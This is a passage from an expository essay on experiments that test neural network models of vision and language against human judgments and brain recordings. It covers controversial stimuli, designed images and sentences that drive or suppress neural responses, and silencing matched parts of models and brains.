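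Golan and colleagues compared nine models in this way. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Most of the models were *discriminative*: they had learned only to map images to labels. The model that best predicted people's ratings was *generative*. It had a separate network for each digit, which had learned what examples of that digit look like, and it classified an image by how well each network could account for it.

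When the researchers paired two discriminative networks, people usually saw no digit in the resulting images, which counted against both networks. Training one of the networks on letters, scrambled digits and other non-digits did not solve the problem. When they paired a discriminative network with a generative one, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model assigned to the image.

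A second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small colour images of ten kinds of object. A hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to model which images are likely, did best overall. On the controversial images, however, it did not differ significantly from two networks trained to resist adversarial changes. On the ordinary photographs, the best model was a standard discriminative network that had first learned from ImageNet. In the digit experiment, the generative models also did worse than the discriminative ones on ordinary digits. We would expect the true model to do best on both kinds of image.

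In both experiments, every model left a large part of people's answers unexplained. The average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings significantly better than any model did. Golan and colleagues wrote that none of the models "approached the noise ceiling", and that even the winning hybrid was "still far from predicting human responses accurately".

Kriegeskorte now thinks generative processes matter for perception as well as for imagination. The experiments are good evidence against the particular discriminative networks that lost, but weaker evidence for his view, because the winners also differed from the losers in other ways. The researchers ruled out one such difference by showing that training ten separate discriminative networks, one for each digit, did not help. But they tested only one trained copy of each model, and another copy might have given different answers.

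### Faces, sentences and the 2026 review

Guo and colleagues gave six networks the same architecture and varied only what they learned, so architecture could not explain any differences between them. In total, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. On random pairs of synthetic faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly. The table shows which networks did best on controversial pairs.

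| Faces | Best networks on controversial pairs |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, seen from the front | Four of the six, all but the two trained to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces |
| Synthetic, seen from different angles | One trained to infer shape, lighting and pose from synthetic faces, and one trained to reconstruct real photographs |
| Photorealistic | One trained to identify people in real photographs, and one trained to classify objects |

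No network was best in every condition, so an experimenter who had used only one kind of face would have named a winner too early. Across all conditions, three networks were statistically tied for first place: one trained to infer shape, lighting and pose, one trained to identify people in real photographs, and one trained to classify objects. None reached the noise ceiling, and for synthetic faces seen from the front, the networks fell further short of it on the controversial pairs. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one architecture and so cannot tell whether another would give the same results.

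Controversial sentences separated the language models too. GPT-2 matched people best, but it failed badly on some sentences that researchers made by swapping words. For example, it rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair preferred the second. For every model, people systematically preferred natural sentences to altered versions that the model rated at least as probable. All nine models are now old, and newer ones would probably avoid many of these errors, but researchers can repeat the search for controversial sentences on any model that gives probabilities to sentences.

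In August 2026 *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published a review of this work by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review connects controversial stimuli to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which chooses the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to be right. For an ordinary 3, A predicts that 99% of people will answer "3" and B predicts 98%, so that answer raises the probability of A only from 50% to 50.3%. For a controversial image, A might predict 90% and B 10%, and the same answer would raise the probability of A to 90%.

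In 2020, Golan and colleagues considered the full calculation too difficult for complex networks and used their score as a shortcut. The calculation also assumes that one of the models is right. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview about the review, Kriegeskorte said that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", although some are clearly less wrong than others. A model could therefore reach a probability of 90% just because its rival is worse, so researchers still need the noise ceiling to tell how good the winner is.

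Controversial stimuli can provide evidence against connectionists' claims that a particular network sees or reads as people do. They also partly answer critics who say that a good match shows little, because at least one of the models has to fail. But they don't test whether a model's units resemble neurons, since a model with very unrealistic units could still match people's answers. They have not yet tested the classical theory either, because none of the models tested applied rules to structured symbols. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that a losing network counts only against the hypothesis it expresses.

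### Designing images that drive chosen neurons

Designing stimuli to excite a neuron is a harder test of a network than predicting the neuron's responses to photographs. If the network responds to a cat's fur and the neuron to its outline, an image designed using the network will probably have more fur, and the neuron will not respond.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, ran this test in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex. Their synthetic images pushed activity at chosen recording sites beyond the levels that occur naturally. The images also controlled whole populations with more independence than had been achieved before, though not perfectly.

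Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, applied the method to the inferior temporal cortex, making only subtle changes to natural photographs. On the first day they recorded from about ten sites, each picking up several neurons, while a monkey looked at natural images. Overnight they fitted an encoding model and used it to compute changes to new photographs that should excite a chosen site or combination of sites without affecting the others. On the second day they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

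At one site, responses to the original photographs ranged from 54 to 294 spikes a second, and the altered photographs raised the average to 514. At a second site, the original range was 78 to 223 and the new average was 252. At a third, the average rose to 152, still within the original range of 27 to 164. Other sites changed little. The researchers also got the average responses of six sites to form a recognisable MIT logo, by treating each of the logo's eleven columns as a target pattern.

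The experiments also showed that the model overestimated the intended effects and underestimated the side effects when the targets were combinations of sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 times the usual spread of the responses, about two and a half times the size of the unintended change on a single image. The model was better at predicting which combinations would be easiest to produce. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that their simulated neurons are still not fully aligned with the real ones.

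Different networks might also fail this test in different ways. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines models fitted to scans of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that tiny targeted changes to images reveal brain-like coding in networks made robust to such changes, but not in standard ones. This is evidence only about the models, since the effect of these changes on the human brain is unknown.

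### Choosing sentences that raise or lower the brain's response

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the idea to the left-hemisphere areas that respond to language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers fitted an encoding model based on GPT2-XL to the average response of these areas, and used it to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 that should produce the strongest responses and the 250 that should produce the weakest. They then scanned new people reading the chosen sentences.

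The strong set included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the weak set "We were sitting on the couch". When the researchers mixed the kinds of sentence together, the response of three new people was 85.7% higher for the strong set than for ordinary sentences, and 97.5% lower for the weak set. When they grouped the sentences by kind and scanned four more people, the response was 12.9% higher for the strong set and 56.6% lower for the weak set. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Across all 1,500 sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people and scans vary.

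This is a strong result, because the model's predictions held for new people and for sentences stranger than any used to fit it. But it is less clear that the model needed most of the information about language in GPT2-XL. Responses were stronger to sentences that were less probable, less grammatical or less plausible. For ordinary sentences, the correlation between the response and GPT2-XL's estimate of the sentence's probability was −0.30. The full encoding model's correlation was the same size, although the simple measure had an advantage because it was compared with the average of ten people's scans, and the encoding model with the average of three. A fairer test would also choose sentences using the simple measure, then compare how far each set moves the response.

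If these experiments had failed, it would have counted against the neuroconnectionists, because their models would have predicted brain responses only when the features of stimuli are correlated in the usual way. Their success makes it hard to maintain that brain scores are entirely artefacts. It does little to answer the objection that networks predict without explaining, because the researchers changed what the subject saw or read, not the mechanism that produced the response. The results also don't count against the classical theory, since it should be possible to find sentences that make neurons more active even if those neurons carry out a symbolic program.

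### Silencing matching parts

A third kind of experiment silences matching parts of a model and a brain. Researchers match a patch of the brain to part of a model, silence that part of the model, and record which tasks it does worse on. They then silence the patch in an animal, with light or a drug, and check whether the animal does worse on the same tasks. Silencing other parts of the same size, in both the model and the brain, shows whether the effect is specific to the matched part.

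The pattern of the deficits matters more than their overall size. In this invented example, the animal and both models each lose an average of five percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Animal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling faces apart | −12 | −10 | −3 |
| Telling cars apart | −2 | −3 | −9 |
| Telling houses apart | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Model A depends on the silenced part much as the animal does, while Model B doesn't, even if both predicted the patch's activity equally well.

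It is hard to decide which part of the model corresponds to the patch. An encoding model usually matches each neuron to a weighted sum of many units, so there may be no small group of units to remove. Researchers can instead remove that weighted combination from the layer's activity, but this also changes the predictions for other neurons that depend on the same units. A real brain may also partly compensate for the silenced patch, which a network can't do unless its design allows it.

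Most of the results covered so far come from changing only the model or only the brain. Toneva, for example, removed information about word length from a language model but did not interfere with the brain. Dhawan silenced neurons only in simulated fly networks, but networks with the same wiring and task showed different deficits, so silencing can distinguish networks that are otherwise very similar. The dyslexia modellers did compare damaged networks with damaged brains, but the brain damage came from illness rather than a controlled experiment, and the modellers already knew which errors they had to reproduce.

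Shiu and colleagues activated, rather than silenced, the same types of neuron in a simulated fly brain and in living flies.

Silencing matched parts of a network and a brain could show that a high brain score does not mean the network works like the brain. It could also weaken the case made by critics from neuroscience, because if a network with crude units correctly predicted the deficits from silencing one patch after another, it would be harder to argue that the biological details it leaves out matter for those tasks. Most outcomes would again be compatible with the classical theory, because a symbolic program also runs on parts that can fail. Deficits show which tasks depend on a part, but usually not whether that part works with symbols.

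### What a test between networks and symbolic theories would need

Researchers can use all three designs more easily to choose between networks than to choose between a network and a symbolic theory, because symbolic theories seldom predict responses to raw images. In the dispute over whether a model of vision must accept images, Bowers et al. argued that researchers should develop models to explain rather than to predict. No experiment can compare the two sides' models as long as each side judges models by a task that the other side's models can't perform.

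Rival models need tasks that they can both perform from the same input. Sentences, invented verbs and artificial languages are good candidates, since the input already consists of separate words or sounds. Line drawings might work too, if both models started from the same description of the lines.

The models also have to produce the same kind of output, preferably a probability for each possible answer. They don't have to be neural networks. Two of the nine language models Golan and colleagues tested were tables of word sequences, and one of their digit models compared an image's pixels with stored examples. The usual calculus-based method of optimising images did not work for one of the digit models, so they changed the images and measured the effects instead. A symbolic grammar that gives probabilities to sentences could be tested against networks in the same way.

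Assigning probabilities to people's responses is hard for a symbolic theory because it has to predict their mistakes as well as what they know. A grammar alone doesn't predict the mistakes people made with Lake and Baroni's artificial language. The theory also needs an account of memory and attention, which its supporters would have to choose before seeing the data.

Connectionists also have to specify their models in advance, especially the training. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, relied on exercises designed to teach the skill under test. If modellers can choose the exercises after seeing what people do, they can fit almost any result. Before the experiment, the two sides should therefore publish the network's training data, the symbolic model's basic symbols and rules, and the results that each would accept as refuting its model. The symbolic side has to do this because its models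 can also be revised to fit the results. In the past-tense debate, when evidence suggested that a verb's sound affects how people form regular past tenses, Albright and Hayes could replace one general rule with many specific ones.

One possible experiment would vary the length of the answer. Lake and Baroni's network failed when the correct answer was longer than any it had seen in training. A rule such as "do it three times" applies to a phrase of any length, so a symbolic theory predicts that people will cope with longer answers, at least if they have pencil and paper to make up for limited memory. If people work like the network, their accuracy should drop sharply. Researchers could search the artificial language for the phrases on which the two predictions differ most and give those to people. But people have had a lifetime of practice with sequences of many lengths, so both sides would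 first have to agree on what practice to give the network.

Even then, behaviour would not settle whether the network was a rival to the symbolic theory or an implementation of it. If a network matched people on the controversial phrases, classical theorists could reply that it had learned to run the symbolic program. To test that reply, researchers would have to use the swapping method described earlier to look inside the network for a pattern that plays the same role whichever word fills it. Finding one would give the classical theorists good support, at least about the network. If a careful search found no such pattern in a network that handled every combination people can handle, that would be a serious problem for the claim that such thinking requires structured symbols.
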